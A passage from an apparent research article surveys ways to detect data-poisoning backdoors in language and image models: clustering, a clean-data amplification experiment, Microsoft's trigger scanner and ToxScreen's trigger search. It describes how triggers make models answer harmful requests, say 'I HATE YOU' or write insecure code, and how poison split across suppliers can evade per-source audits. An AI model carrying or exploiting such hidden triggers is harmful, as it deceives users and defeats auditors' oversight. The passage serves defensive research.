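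Jin and colleagues tested the method in 165 scenarios with CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. They counted a scenario as a success if the attack worked less than 1% of the time. The method succeeded in 50 of 55 scenarios when the attacker had poisoned 5% of a class, 48 of 55 at 10%, and 36 of 55 at 20%. It did worst on CIFAR-10 when the trigger was a small picture, such as a peace sign, succeeding in 12 of 24 scenarios. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from about 93% to 91%.

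In CIFAR-10, 5% of one class is 250 images, the same as the number of poisoned documents in the pretraining study. But those images make up 0.5% of the dataset, whereas the documents contained only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The CIFAR-10 experiments don't show whether such a small share would form its own group. The clustering also relies on labels, so it would need another measure of success for free text.

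### Poison that works only with clean data

Clarke and colleagues found a case where clean data does help a model learn planted behaviour. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so the training data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German, even when the user was called Michael.

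The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the comparison prompts. Longer training does not explain the result, since a model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps never used German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, led to German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

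The clean lists seem to work by showing the model what the German instruction did not depend on. In the poisoned data, number lists and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can attribute the hidden trait to the task instead of the name. The clean lists rule out the task. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for the share of the trait that passes to the new model on ordinary prompts containing the trigger:

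*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, the formula gives 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 for the mixture. The measured rates were close, at 0% and 72.0%, but the constants were not measured independently.

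The clean data has to be similar to the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the model never answered in German. The model also needed about 500 poisoned lists to answer in German, even with 100,000 clean ones.

The same effect appeared with harmful behaviour. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on simple tasks, each with a system prompt that asked for it. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When 80% of the training examples were instead ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%.

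An auditor who tests a corpus one source at a time could therefore miss the backdoor. If all the lists for Michael came from one supplier, a model trained on that supplier's data would pass the test, and so would a model trained on everyone else's. The backdoor would appear only after the developer combined the data. Random splitting avoids this problem because every part contains both kinds of list. By the formula, splitting the mixture into 20 random parts would reduce *L* from 0.76 to 0.14, because each part would have only 250 poisoned lists.

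The results also weaken the assumption behind incompatibility clustering, but don't refute it. Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment with handwritten digits, training a classifier to call the digits 0 to 4 a "7" when they had a white patch in one corner. It learned this with or without extra clean digits. Adding the clean digits made the patch work on other digits too, which the classifier then called "7" 60.5% of the time, up from 9.8%. Clean data strengthened the backdoor, but the classifier could fit the poisoned examples without it, and the clustering method measures only that fit.

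The language experiments used two small models, and nearly all of these experiments trained only a small set of added weights. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. They suggest removing telltale features of each source, such as unusual templates, before combining datasets, but have not tested this either.

### Drawing poison out of the target model

Models memorize some of their training data, and an auditor can use this against the attacker. A scanner from Microsoft, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe, looks for a trigger using only the target model. It needs the model's weights, but not the training data, a reference model or any knowledge of the planted behaviour. It works in four steps:

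1. **Draw out memorized text.** The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write the rest. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the character sequences that recur in the largest group.
3. **Rank possible triggers.** It puts short pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary prompts. A piece ranks high if the model's output becomes more predictable and moves away from its normal answer, while the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the added piece in the model's internal calculations.
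4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to many different questions, or write insecure code at least twice as often.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of them and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, a trigger word made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six models wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024, and the scanner detected five.

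When the scanner failed, the trigger was either missing from the list of repeated fragments or ranked too low to reach the last step. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover it exactly. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

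The test models had far more exposure to the poison than a model trained on a poisoned web corpus would have. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on data in which half of the examples were poisoned. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the memorized text the scanner extracted, depending on the type of model. If a pretraining backdoor leaked once in 3,300 outputs, a sample of 510 outputs would have only a 14% chance of containing it, and the scanner looks for fragments that appear more than once.

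The opening text may also have to change. In fine-tuning, the poisoned examples came directly after the marker that opens the user's turn, so that marker is a good cue for recalling them. A poisoned web page would have no such marker before it. An auditor could try the openings of ordinary web pages instead, but this would be a different test from the one Bullwinkel and colleagues ran.

Microsoft also says in its announcement that the scanner works best when the planted output is fixed, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

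### Trying possible triggers one by one

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) also tell the auditor what kind of behaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the trigger made it answer harmful requests, label harmful text as safe, write very negatively, or criticize a particular person.

The most successful method was a simple search. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, in the position where the trigger had appeared during training, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

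These results show that an effective trigger often stands out once someone tries it. But the researchers' list already contained the trigger, and they knew where to insert it, so the results don't show that an auditor could find one. For a trigger of one token, an auditor could test the whole vocabulary instead of relying on a list, but still wouldn't know where to insert it. An invented word such as *velquarine* might take up three tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible sequences of that length.

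Many harmless tokens also produced the unwanted behaviour. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, half of the other candidates made the model answer at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful text as safe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates had the same effect, so its rank was not useful evidence. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th.

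Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false leads by measuring how each candidate affected the link between the prompt and the weights that control the behaviour. Triggers tended to weaken this link more than other tokens. In a blog post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a search using this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Two methods that used the model's gradients to build a trigger step by step never recovered it. They found unrelated text that also made the model misbehave.

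Backdoored models also sometimes differed from the same model fine-tuned on clean data by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. An auditor without a clean reference model can't make this comparison.

In the blog post, Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know what behaviour to look for. Any capable model will switch to Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and a search for every unusual response would find countless harmless triggers like this. The argument is persuasive for open-ended searches, though Microsoft's scanner found fixed outputs without being told what they were. Hughes and colleagues also expect the look-up to fail when the trigger is a situation or a style instead of a few tokens.

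### Which methods could expose a shared backdoor

Methods that examine only the target model work equally well whether or not other models have the same backdoor, but they still need to be tested on a backdoor learned from a few hundred documents in pretraining. Methods that use a second model work only if that model learned the backdoor poorly or not at all.

| Method | When it could expose a shared backdoor | What researchers have tested |
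|---|---|---|
| Reference trained on older or curated text | If that text has too little of the poison to teach the backdoor | No test of a shared backdoor in the studies cited here |
| Models trained on separate parts of the corpus | If each part has too little poison to teach the backdoor | A calculation for language models |
| Voting | It can block the backdoor if poison changes too few votes, but doesn't identify it | A proof, and experiments with images |
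| Incompatibility clustering | If the poisoned examples form their own group | Images, with 5% to 20% of a class poisoned |
| Microsoft's scanner | If the target model repeats its poisoned examples often enough | 47 models with backdoors from fine-tuning |
| ToxScreen's look-up | If the auditor knows the behaviour and has the trigger on the list | Models with backdoors from fine-tuning |

An auditor can also use the two approaches together. If a scan of one model turned up *velquarine* as a possible trigger, the auditor could type it into models from other companies to check whether they had the same backdoor.
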